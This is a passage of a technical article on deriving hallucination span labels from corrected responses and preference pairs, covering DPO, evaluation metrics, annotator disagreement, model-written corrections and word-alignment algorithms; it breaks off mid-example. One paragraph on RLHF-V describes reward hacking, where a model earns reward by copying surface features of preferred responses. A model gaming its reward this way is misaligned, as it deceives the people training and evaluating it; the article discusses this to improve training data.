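# Automatic labelling of hallucinated spans from corrections and preference data

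## Hallucinated spans, corrections and preference data

A hallucination is text, written by a large language model, that neither the model's source material nor the facts support. Automatic labelling methods aim to find the unsupported spans of words without a person having to mark them. They compare a flawed response with a better one and treat the words that differ as possible errors. Researchers use these labels to train programs that detect hallucinations, or to train language models that produce fewer of them.

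### Two meanings of hallucination

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world. Faithfulness can be checked against the input, such as an article to summarise, an image to describe or a restaurant's data record, but checking factuality requires finding evidence first.

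A true sentence can still count as a hallucination if text is judged only against its source. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) used this standard in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, where they tried to detect hallucinations from a language model's internal states, a technique known as probing. In their example, the source relates that a man called Deckard can now buy his wife Iran a Nubian goat. The summary "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source by turning the wife into a country. The sentence "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is an extrinsic hallucination because the source neither states nor contradicts it, although CH-Wang and colleagues accept that it is true.

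A corrector who works strictly from the source would delete the remark about British goats, while one who works from general knowledge would leave it. Labels derived from corrections therefore depend on the corrector's standard. The terminology is also unsettled, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes. A broad definition covers both cases by treating a hallucinated span as a run of words in a model's output that the source does not support, where the source may be an image, a document or the facts.

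### Responses, spans and tokens

A response is the whole text a model returns for one prompt. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens. Span labels convert easily into token labels. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a benchmark that pools 6,461 hand-labelled responses from six datasets, labels a token 1 if it overlaps a marked span and 0 if it does not.

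In their data, the average response has 97.1 words, of which 10.5 are hallucinated, so a reader told only that the response contains a hallucination can't tell which ten or so words are wrong. The proportion varies from 3% of the words in one set of summaries to almost 47% in another. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier work addressed whether a response contains a hallucination, although many applications need its location.

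CH-Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to mark minimal spans, the smallest pieces of text that would need changing to make an ungrounded response grounded. In one example, a turkey in bowling is three consecutive strikes according to the source but four according to the response. Only the word "four" belongs in the span, because replacing it corrects the sentence.

This definition identifies the hallucination as the text a corrector would have to change, so a record of what a corrector did change looks like an obvious substitute for the annotation.

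### Corrections and preference judgements

A correction begins with one flawed response, which a person or another model then repairs:

- Rejected response: "Four consecutive strikes is known as a turkey."
- Accepted response: "Three consecutive strikes is known as a turkey."

The rejected response is the flawed or less preferred text, and the accepted response is the corrected or preferred one. Two responses form an edited pair when someone made one by changing parts of the other. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected such pairs for image descriptions in *RLHF-V*. The responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

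A preference judgement asks for less. A person or a model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the accepted response and the rejected response together make a preference pair. In ordinary preference data a model has written the two responses separately, which makes them an independent pair:

- Rejected response: "Four consecutive strikes is known as a turkey."
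- Accepted response: "You get a turkey by bowling three strikes in a row."

The error is the same as before, but five of the eight words in the rejected response now have no counterpart in the accepted one, and only one of the five is wrong. The judge may have liked the friendlier wording and not cared about the number. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, describe this as a limitation of the usual preference methods, which do not reveal what made one text better than the other. Long responses also make the choice itself doubtful. Yu and colleagues observed that annotators often cannot agree on a ranking when each response has its own merits and flaws.

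### Detectors, reward models and two losses

A detector takes in a response, usually together with its source, and gives each token or span a probability of being hallucinated. A threshold turns the probabilities into yes-or-no labels. CH-Wang and colleagues compute the probability from the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it produces while processing text. Su and colleagues instead train a language model to write out the hallucinated passages, then look up their positions in the response. Both kinds of detector learn from examples with marked spans, but people have marked few such examples.

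A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers train it on preference pairs and then use its scores to train a language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard training loss, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In that model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

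$$
\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the accepted response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The reward model $r_\phi$ has adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for a pair is about 0.31 if the accepted response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training lowers the average loss, which pushes the scores of accepted responses above those of rejected ones.

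Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual training objective, which seeks high reward but penalises the language model for drifting far from its starting point. They showed that one can express the reward through the trained model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels, leaving

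$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\big], \qquad
\begin{aligned}
d_w &= \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\\
d_l &= \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference. So $d_w$ and $d_l$ measure, on a log scale, how much more probable training has made the accepted and rejected responses, respectively. Minimising the loss makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the steps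 are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Neither formula contains anything about individual words. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens,

$$
\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),
$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Every term in the sum has the same weight, as Yu and colleagues stress. On the independent bowling pair, DPO pushes down on "consecutive" and "known" in the same way as on "four". A token-level reward, a training score for each token instead of one for the whole response, could put the pressure on "four" alone, provided that somebody had first worked out that "four" was the culprit.

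### Scoring a set of labels

Suppose a response has 100 words, 10 of them hallucinated, which is close to the average in Huang and Lane's benchmark. A labelling method marks 12 words, 6 of them correctly.

| | Hallucinated | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 6 (true positives, TP) | 6 (false positives, FP) |
| Unmarked | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 84 (true negatives, TN) |

A false positive is a supported word that the method marks as hallucinated, and a false negative is a hallucinated word that it leaves unmarked. Precision is the share of marked words that deserve the mark, and recall is the share of hallucinated words that the method finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

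$$
P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{6}{12} = 0.50, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.55
$$

Plain accuracy is useless here. The method labels 90 of the 100 words correctly, and so would a method that never marked anything.

F1 has a weakness of its own, which is that it ignores the true negatives and rises with the share of hallucinated words. A method that marks every word scores 0.18 on this response, but would score 0.67 on one where half the words are hallucinated, without having detected anything in either. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

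$$
\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{6\cdot 84 - 6\cdot 4}{\sqrt{12\cdot 10\cdot 90\cdot 88}} \approx 0.49
$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is the level of random marking and 1 means perfect labels. If a method marks everything or nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

The unit of counting also matters. Huang and Lane count tokens and Su and colleagues count characters, so long spans weigh more than short ones. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate how much of each predicted span the annotated spans cover, and vice versa, then average over spans. A one-word error then counts as much as a ten-word error, and a span with slightly wrong boundaries still gets partial credit.

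### Why hand labelling is slow and annotators disagree

An annotator must split a response into claims, check each claim against the source, and decide which words to mark as hallucinated. Checking a summary means reading the whole article. CH-Wang and colleagues began with a team of 17 annotators and a pilot of 50 annotations per task, checked the results, and rewrote the guidelines. Three annotators then labelled each response, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it. Gunjal and colleagues admitted only annotators who passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy, but let them skip a few words when a sentence had too many segments to mark.

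Despite this care, the annotators did not agree closely. CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for dialogue replies and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. These values measure agreement only on whether a response contains any hallucination, which is easier to judge than where the hallucination is. When marking locations, the annotators mostly agreed about which item was wrong but differed about where the span began and ended. For example, one annotator marked "high rated" in a restaurant description and another marked only "high".

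In the same study, another professional annotator labelled the test responses after studying the training data with all the annotators' marks and receiving feedback on a pilot round. This annotator's span F1 was 0.84 on dialogue, 0.56 on restaurants and 0.40 on news summaries, measured against the reconciled labels with partial credit for overlap. Much of the difference between dialogue and summaries is probably due to the amount of source text to check, which was a single sentence for the dialogue replies and a full article for the summaries.

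Later datasets show similar disagreement. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) relabelled the English validation set of a shared task by hand. Its spans had an average intersection over union of 0.43 with the official ones, meaning that, on average, the text marked by both sides was 43% of the text marked by either. The suspected causes were different guidelines and the lack of the exact reference documents. In *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled 100 long answers and reached a character-level kappa of 0.58. Agreement was lowest for image descriptions. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) reports that 80–86% of the characters marked by any of three annotators were marked by only one. Annotators differed, for example, on whether to include a correct elaboration attached to a misidentified object.

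Some of the disagreement between annotators is about whether a hallucination is present, not just where it starts and ends. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) reports that agreement on spans improves when the comparison is limited to cases where annotators already agree that a hallucination is present. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic corpus, reports high agreement, with a character-level F1 of 0.88 between experts and reviewers. However, the reviewers were verifying existing annotations, which probably leads to higher agreement than annotating unmarked text would.

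Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard for judging automatic ones. If a comparison of two texts marks "high" and the annotator marked "high rated", the automatic label scores lower, even though both identify the same error.

Comparing texts would at least set the span boundaries mechanically. An edit-derived label marks a word as hallucinated if the accepted response changed or removed it. Machine-translation researchers have long labelled translated words in a similar way, by comparing them with a human correction. Preference pairs already exist in large numbers, and every correction provides a record of what changed. But an accepted response may change accurate words and keep false ones, so it is unclear how far comparing two texts can replace an annotator.

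## Why a corrected word is taken to be a hallucinated word

A comparison of two texts shows that somebody changed a word, but not why. Reading the change as a sign of hallucination takes four premises, three about the corrector and one about the program that compares the texts:

1. Completeness: the corrector found every hallucination in the rejected response.
2. Restraint: the corrector changed nothing else.
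3. Sound replacements: whatever the corrector wrote instead is itself right.
4. Recoverable edits: the alignment, which matches the words of the two texts, recovers the edits that the corrector actually made.

Let $H$ be the set of hallucinated words in the rejected response, $C$ the set of words that the corrector changed or removed, and $M$ the set that the comparison marks. Completeness puts every word of $H$ in $C$, restraint puts every word of $C$ in $H$, and recoverable edits make $M$ and $C$ the same set:

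$$
H \subseteq C, \quad C \subseteq H, \quad M = C \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; M = H
$$

The marked words are then exactly the hallucinated ones. This derivation does not require the replacement words to be correct, but their correctness matters because developers later use the accepted response as an example of text without hallucinations.

### How each premise can fail

Imagine a photo of one big white dog on a red sofa with two cushions. A model describes it wrongly and a careful person corrects the description:

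- Rejected response: "The photo shows a big black dog and a big white dog on a red sofa with three cushions."
- Accepted response: "The photo shows a big white dog on a red sofa with two cushions."

The right labels cover "a big black dog and" and "three".

Completeness fails if the corrector removes the extra dog but doesn't count the cushions. The incorrect "three" then appears in both texts, so the comparison leaves it unmarked, which is a false negative. This error can't be detected from the two texts alone, because the corrector may have either approved an unchanged word or never checked it.

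If the corrector also changes "photo" to "picture" and "sofa" to "couch", the comparison marks both original words as hallucinated, producing two false positives. Cutting too much causes the same kind of error. If the corrector ends the sentence at "sofa" to avoid counting the cushions, the comparison marks "with" and "cushions" as well as "three", although the photo does show cushions.

An unsound replacement has different effects depending on whether the word it replaces was correct. If the corrector changes "red" to "blue" when the sofa is red, restraint has also failed. The label on "red" is a false positive, and the accepted response contains a hallucination that the rejected one did not. If the corrector changes "three" to "four" when both are wrong, the label on "three" is still right, but treating the accepted response as clean makes "four" a false negative there.

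Even when the corrector makes no mistakes, an edit may be impossible to recover from the two finished texts. Here the corrector deleted the five words "a big black dog and", but deleting "big black dog and a" or "black dog and a big" would have left the same accepted response. A program that has only the two texts therefore cannot determine which words were deleted. If it picks the last option, it marks the "big" that describes the real white dog and leaves the "big" that describes the invented black one unmarked. Counted word by word, this error produces two false positives and two false negatives.

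### People who correct segments in place

The clearest attempt to make the premises true is RLHF-V, the collection of human corrections by Yu and colleagues. They began by asking what a difference between two responses consists of, and wrote it as a sum:

$$
Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n
$$

The equation only sorts differences into kinds. $Y_p$ is the real preference, or what makes the accepted response better, such as being more trustworthy or more helpful. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, a feature that accepted responses happen to share but that is unrelated to why people prefer them, such as frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is linguistic variance, or different ways of saying the same thing. In the independent bowling pair, the change from "four" to "three" belongs to $Y_p$ and most of the remaining rewording to $Y_n$. If accepted responses throughout the dataset addressed the reader as "you", that habit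 would belong to $Y_s$.

Yu and colleagues worried that a model could learn the shallow bias during training and earn reward by copying a surface feature, which is a form of reward hacking. Linguistic variance has no consistent direction, but it means the model needs more data to learn the real preference. Both harm edit-derived labels immediately, because each label comes from a single pair and there is nothing to average over. A detector trained on many such labels could probably average out much of the linguistic variance, but not a word habit that always separates rejected responses from accepted ones.

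Removing $Y_s$ and $Y_n$ is not quite enough to make the labels correct, because $Y_p$ also covers helpfulness. If a corrector replaces a dull but true detail with a more useful one, the change reflects a real preference, but the true detail is wrongly labelled as hallucinated. RLHF-V addresses this by asking correctors to fix the hallucinated segments of a response, not to improve it in general.

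Yu and colleagues gathered about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing instruction dataset and others written by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as requests for image descriptions. Muffin, a vision-language model (one that takes an image and a prompt and returns text), wrote the responses, and human annotators corrected the hallucinated segments in the text. The two versions share their style and phrasing wherever the annotator made no change, so the difference between them should contain little shallow bias or linguistic variance. *RLAIF-V* (2024) aims to limit the same bias and variance between separately written responses by controlling how a model generates them.

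Unlike ranking or marking, a correction also gives both the faulty words and their replacement. Yu and colleagues give the example of a question about the time on a clock, where an annotator may prefer one of two answers even if both are wrong. They make a related objection to the data of Gunjal and colleagues, whose annotators marked inaccurate parts but did not correct them.

At 2.65 corrected segments per 64.4-word response, the annotators made one correction for every 24 words or so, and about 3,700 in the whole dataset. The segments fell into these types:

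| Type of error | Share of corrected segments |
|---|---|
| Objects | 41.2% |
| Positions | 20.3% |
| Numbers | 16.5% |
| Attributes | 10.0% |
| Actions | 5.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 6.8% |

The mix of error types affects the labels. A wrong number or colour usually takes a one-word replacement, which is easy to recover from the finished texts. An object that isn't in the image often has to be removed along with its article, its adjectives and whatever the response claimed about it, so long deletions like the one in the dog example are likely in this category, which is the largest. Errors in position and number make up another 37%, and an annotator can easily miss them, because "three cushions" sounds as plausible as "two cushions" unless the annotator counts the cushions in the image.

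In-place correction is therefore strongest on restraint, which is built into the task. Completeness and sound replacements depend on how observant the annotator is. Sixty-odd words and one image are much less to check than a news article and its summary, but annotators in the hand-labelling studies also missed errors and disagreed about them, and correcting errors instead of highlighting them does not make a person more observant. Yu and colleagues nevertheless trusted the corrections enough to give corrected words extra weight in training.

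### Corrections written by models

Human corrections are expensive, so most larger collections of edited pairs have used a model as the corrector. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) put the cost of 16,000 preference pairs at $4,800 with human annotators, $1,600 with GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) and $600 with their own pipeline.

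Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method of this kind, hallucination-aware direct preference optimisation (HA-DPO), in *Beyond Hallucinations*. They had a vision-language model describe 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset with human descriptions of many regions of each image and an average of 21 objects per image. GPT-4 then received each description and the human annotations, but not the image. It classed each sentence as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, rewrote the hallucinated ones and was supposed to keep the rest.

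The human annotations let GPT-4 check a description against something other than its own judgment, but they are incomplete, and the prompt reserved "cannot judge" for subjective matters such as atmosphere. In a worked example from Zhao and colleagues, a model described people skiing down a slope, with trees in the background and a blue sky with some clouds. GPT-4 classed the sentence about the sky as a hallucination because no annotation mentioned sky or clouds. It rejected the trees and the snow-covered slope for the same reason, even though it cited an annotation about skiers on a snowy hill when judging another sentence. Annotators describing a ski slope may well leave out the sky, so the lack of an annotation is poor evidence that the sky is missing from the photo.

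GPT-4 also replaced the original claims in this example with different ones instead of repairing them. It replaced the claim about the sky with a statement that the skiers had helmets, goggles and ski poles, and the claim about a person standing at the top of the slope with one about a woman smiling at the camera. These statements may all be true, so the replacements may be sound, but a word comparison would mark nearly everything in the old sentences as hallucinated. GPT-4 also reworded the closing sentence about the mood of the image after classing it as correct, which directly violates restraint.

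Zhao and colleagues then matched the writing styles of the corrected and original texts, which helps training but makes the pairs unsuitable for labelling. The corrected texts had sounded like GPT-4 and the originals like the smaller model, so DPO could learn the difference in style instead of the difference in truth. RLHF-V calls this problem shallow bias. When Zhao and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4, a small vision-language model, on pairs with mismatched styles, it began to repeat itself, and at one setting only 26% of the four-word sequences in its output were distinct. With matched styles, 90% were distinct.

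To match the styles, GPT-4 rewrote both the hallucinated and the corrected description in three different versions, which gave 6,000 texts of each kind. This reduced shallow bias because both sides now had GPT-4's style, but it increased linguistic variance because each side was paraphrased separately. For a program that compares words, the two texts in a rewritten pair are close to independent. GPT-4 was also instructed not to add information, but its paraphrases were not always faithful, and one version of the skiing text added that the trees were "lush". Getting word labels from this kind of data therefore requires the texts from before the restyling.

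*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) objects to the restyling for a different reason, which is that neither text now resembles what the model in training would write. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, measured this kind of drift on 200 hallucinated descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. They calculated how probable each corrected text was under LLaVA-1.5 compared with the original, averaged per token. GPT-4V's corrections were much less probable than the originals, whereas LLaVA-1.5's own corrections were about as probable. The measure does not count altered words, and both correctors had also been told to add detail, but the result suggests that a stronger model adds its own phrasing to a correction as well as its knowledge.

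Xiao and colleagues split the corrector's work between two models, in a method they call hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO). GPT-4 and GPT-4V first labelled a small set of responses sentence by sentence, giving each hallucination's type, the reason and a severity from 1 to 3. GPT-4 labelled image descriptions using Visual Genome's annotations, while GPT-4V labelled answers to reasoning questions using only the image. The team trained a detector on these labels and used it to list the hallucinations in new responses. LLaVA-1.5 then rewrote each response using that list.

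On a test set that Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand, the detector had a precision of 87.8% and a recall of 88.8%. GPT-4V, given two examples in its prompt, reached a recall of 98.7% but a precision of only 59.7%, so about four in ten of the segments it flagged were not hallucinated. The trained detector is the better guide for a rewriter, but on this test set it still misses about one in nine hallucinated segments, which reduces completeness. About one in eight of its flags is wrong and may lead the rewriter to change something true, which reduces restraint.

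The rewriter can also mishandle the list. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, note that a rewritten response can keep the original hallucination (a failure of completeness), introduce another unsupported claim (a failure of sound replacement) or lose useful information (a failure of restraint). They had two newer models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, judge the 8,386 pairs that the HSA-DPO team had released, and accepted a pair if either model approved it. The judges rejected 568 pairs, or 6.8%. When Alqahtani and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, the judges rejected 1,254, or 15.0%. The pairs had not changed, so the rejection rate depends heavily on the prompt, and without a human audit we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

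### When a model's judgement decides what to correct

Xiao and colleagues' pipeline builds the pairs without ground-truth data, which they present as an advantage but which is also a weakness for labelling. A label from such a pair shows only that one model flagged a sentence and another changed a word in it. If the writer and the corrector make the same mistake, such as counting three cushions where there are two, the corrector leaves "three" alone and the comparison labels it as supported. A new detector trained on these labels learns to accept such errors too. If the test labels come from the same corrector, accepting them even raises the detector's score. The missed errors are not a random sample, because they are the ones that are hardest for models to detect.

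A model may find few hallucinations when it corrects responses without outside help. Xiao and colleagues removed the detector and had LLaVA-1.5 rewrite the responses without a list of faults. After training on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned non-existent objects in 42.1% of its image descriptions, compared with 46.3% before any such training and 5.3% after training on the pairs made with the detector. The test measures the trained model rather than the pairs, but the most likely explanation is that the unaided rewriter left most of the hallucinations in place. A stronger corrector helps, but it may hallucinate too. In a 2023 human evaluation by Yu and colleagues, 45.9% of GPT-4V's own responses contained obvious hallucinations. Newer models are much better, but their corrections may still contain errors if nobody checks them.

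Edit-derived labels can also be wrong because the corrector rejected a sound claim. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier compares answers with medical guidelines and a rewriter fixes the claims that the verifier refutes. In an audit of 160 cases, 59 were true hallucinations, and 38 of these ended up corrected and clean. In 15 other cases, the verifier refuted a correct claim and the rewriter turned it into an error. An edit-derived label would mark the true claim as hallucinated and treat the false one as its correction. In 11 more cases, the original claim was medically defensible but missing from the available guidelines, and the rewriter weakened it until the verifier no longer refuted it.

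The remedy is evidence from a source other than the corrector. Human annotations are the most direct kind, if they are thorough. Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts by hand on about 250 sentences describing 20 images. With Visual Genome's annotations alone, GPT-4 was right 88.3% of the time. After people added more facts about each image, this rose to 95.8%, and the share of its hallucination verdicts that were correct rose from 88.8% to 97.8%. The gain in precision fits the skiing example, since fewer true details look invented when the notes are more complete. However, people added these facts for an evaluation, not for the 2,000 training images, so the verdicts behind the training pairs were probably closer to the lower figures.

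Object detectors, which are trained to locate things in images rather than describe them, offer a cheaper check. Lim and colleagues had a model correct its own descriptions, but two detectors, YOLO and Grounding DINO, first had to agree on whether each object was present. If they disagreed, two Qwen3-VL vision-language models checked the object and also had to agree. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* also cross-checks detectors against each other, according to a survey by Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*. Guo and colleagues also describe HalluciDoctor, which turns a text's claims into questions, puts them to several vision-language models and looks for answers that conflict with the text.

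Requiring two verifiers to agree prevents more wrong corrections when their mistakes are independent. Suppose that each verifier catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly objects to 10% of true statements. If their mistakes are unrelated and a correction requires both to object, they wrongly object to only 1% of true statements but catch only 81% of hallucinations. If they always make the same mistakes, the figures stay at 90% and 10%, and the second verifier adds nothing. Lim and colleagues have two differently designed detectors for objects, but rely on the two Qwen3-VL models alone for attributes and relationships. Models from one family are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement about the colour of a dog is weaker evidence than the detectors' agreement that there is a dog.

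Having more models judge the finished corrections does not remove the circularity. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of repairing answers based on retrieved documents. Three model judges ranked the methods in the same order but disagreed sharply about how many answers still contained hallucinations. Such judges may be good enough for choosing between correctors, but they do not reliably measure how complete the corrections are. In one of the paper's examples, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about the menu taken from the source. The new text would pass a simple check against the source, but it did not correct anything.

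### Ranking the sources of edited pairs

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, divide the ways of making preference pairs into injecting errors, correcting errors and sampling several responses from the model. They favour sampling for training because injected and corrected texts drift away from what the model would write. Labelling, however, needs two texts that differ only where one of them is wrong. Injecting errors produces such pairs almost by construction, but the injected errors may not resemble those that models make. The ranking of corrections below, from best to worst, is based on how the pairs were made, not on a direct comparison of their label errors.

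| Source of the edited pair | Completeness | Restraint | Sound replacements | Recoverable edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People correct segments in place (Yu and colleagues) | Good, but depends on attention | Good, built into the task | Good | Good for swapped words, less so for long deletions |
| 2. A model corrects with outside evidence, before restyling or enrichment (Zhao and colleagues, Lim and colleagues) | Fair, limited by the evidence | Fair, with some true details removed | Fairly good | Fair, poor where whole sentences change |
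| 3. A trained detector lists faults and a model rewrites (Xiao and colleagues) | Fair, limited by the detector | Uncertain, since the model rewrites the whole response | Uncertain without ground truth | Fair |
| 4. A model rewrites without a list of faults | Poor | Uncertain | Poor | Fair |
| 5. The pairs in row 2 after restyling or enrichment | As in row 2 | Poor, given up on purpose | Fair, with new claims added | Poor |

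The second and third places are close. GPT-4 with Visual Genome's annotations and the HSA-DPO detector were about equally accurate on their respective tests, although one test measured accuracy by sentence and the other by segment. Outside evidence ranks higher because the replacements in HA-DPO draw on what people recorded about the image, while those in HSA-DPO draw on LLaVA-1.5's interpretation of it.

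After removing the errors, Lim and colleagues enrich the text with missing visual details so that the accepted response does not become too bare. They verify the enriched text again and discard it if it still fails after a few attempts. This protects the accuracy of the accepted response but does not limit the edits to errors. As with restyling, the damage to the labels is avoidable, because the pipeline produces a corrected text before the enriched one. A dataset that kept both could use the corrected text for labelling and the enriched text for training.

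## How two texts are aligned and the changed words marked

Once a correction exists, a short program can turn it into labels in five steps:

1. Tokenise: split both texts into units, normally words.
2. Align: match the units of the rejected response with those of the accepted one, in order.
3. Read off the operations: the alignment amounts to a list of words to keep, substitute, delete or insert.
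4. Label: give each substituted or deleted word in the rejected response a 1, for hallucinated, and each kept word a 0.
5. Pass the labels down: give each word piece the label of its word.

### A worked example

Take an invented pair of image descriptions:

- Rejected response: "A man in a red jacket rides a bicycle past two parked cars."
- Accepted response: "A woman in a red coat rides a bicycle past three parked cars near a shop."

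Without the full stops, the rejected response has 13 words and the accepted one has 16. They align like this:

| Rejected | Accepted | Operation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | keep | 0 |
| man | woman | substitute | 1 |
| in a red | in a red | keep | 0 for each word |
| jacket | coat | substitute | 1 |
| rides a bicycle past | rides a bicycle past | keep | 0 for each word |
| two | three | substitute | 1 |
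| parked cars | parked cars | keep | 0 for each word |
| (nothing) | near a shop | insert three words | no word to label |

Three substitutions and three insertions make six edits, or 6/16 = 0.375 edits per word of the accepted response. The program marks "man", "jacket" and "two".

Suppose the image shows a woman in a red jacket on a scooter, passing three parked cars. The hallucinated words are "man", "bicycle" and "two". Two of the program's three marks are right, so precision is 2/3. It found two of the three hallucinated words, so recall is also 2/3. The corrector caused both errors by replacing "jacket", which was correct, and overlooking "bicycle".

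### Finding the fewest edits

The standard way to align two texts is to look for the smallest number of single-word edits that turns one into the other. This number is the Levenshtein distance. Let $r_1,\dots,r_m$ be the words of the rejected response and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ those of the accepted one. Let $D(i,j)$ be the fewest edits that turn the first $i$ words of the rejected response into the first $j$ words of the accepted one. If one side is empty, the only option is to delete or insert everything, so $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Otherwise

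$$
D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}
D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{delete } r_i\\
D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{insert } a_j\\
D(i-1,j-1)+[r_i\neq a_j] & \text{keep or substitute } r_i
\end{cases}
$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they are the same. The program fills in a table of these values from the top left, so that every cell needs only its neighbours above, to the left and diagonally between them. The table for the ends of the two bicycle sentences looks like this:

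| | (start) | three | parked | cars | near | a | shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| two | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| parked | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| cars | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right cell gives four edits for these words. The first ten words on each side add two more, which makes six.

To find which words changed, the program does a back-trace: it goes from the bottom right cell to the top left and checks at each cell which of the three options produced its value. Here the 4 came from the 3 on its left (insert "shop"), the 3 from the 2 (insert "a") and the 2 from the 1 (insert "near"). The next two steps are diagonal and add nothing to the distance, so "cars" and "parked" are kept. The last diagonal step adds 1 and replaces "two" with "three".

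The bicycle pair has only one path with the fewest edits, but other pairs, such as the descriptions of the white dog on the red sofa, have several, so the program needs a rule for ties. If it keeps a word whenever it can while working backwards, it correctly marks "a big black dog and". But if the rejected response had put the real dog first, as in "a big white dog and a big black dog", the same rule would mark "dog and a big black", which includes the real dog's noun and leaves out the invented dog's. A program that instead deletes a word whenever it can gets the second sentence right and the first one wrong. The rule for ties therefore decides the labels whenever an invented phrase repeats words from a true one, though few descriptions of labelling pipelines would mention it.

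### Moving blocks and matching the longest block first

Levenshtein edits cannot move words. If a corrector moves a phrase to the end of a sentence, the method deletes it in one place and inserts it in another, and the program marks every word of the phrase. Translation edit rate (TER) adds the shift, which moves a whole word sequence as one edit. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) introduced TER in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* to measure how much a person would have to edit a machine translation to make it match a reference translation. TER is the number of shifts and single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions, divided by the length of the reference. A greedy search repeatedly makes the shift that saves the most other edits, until no shift helps, and the table method above counts the remaining edits.

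The SequenceMatcher class in Python's standard *difflib* library instead finds the longest unbroken run of words that both texts share and fixes it as a match. It then repeats this on the words to the left and right of the run until nothing matches. Its documentation warns that this does not give the fewest edits, but says that the matches tend to "look right" to people. The two dog sentences support this, because the longest shared run in each includes all the words for the real dog, so SequenceMatcher marks the invented dog whichever of the two comes first.

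The method does worse when the longest run is in the wrong place. In this invented pair, suppose that "man" and "two" are the only errors and that the corrector also moved a phrase:

- Rejected response: "Near the shop a tall man rides past two red cars."
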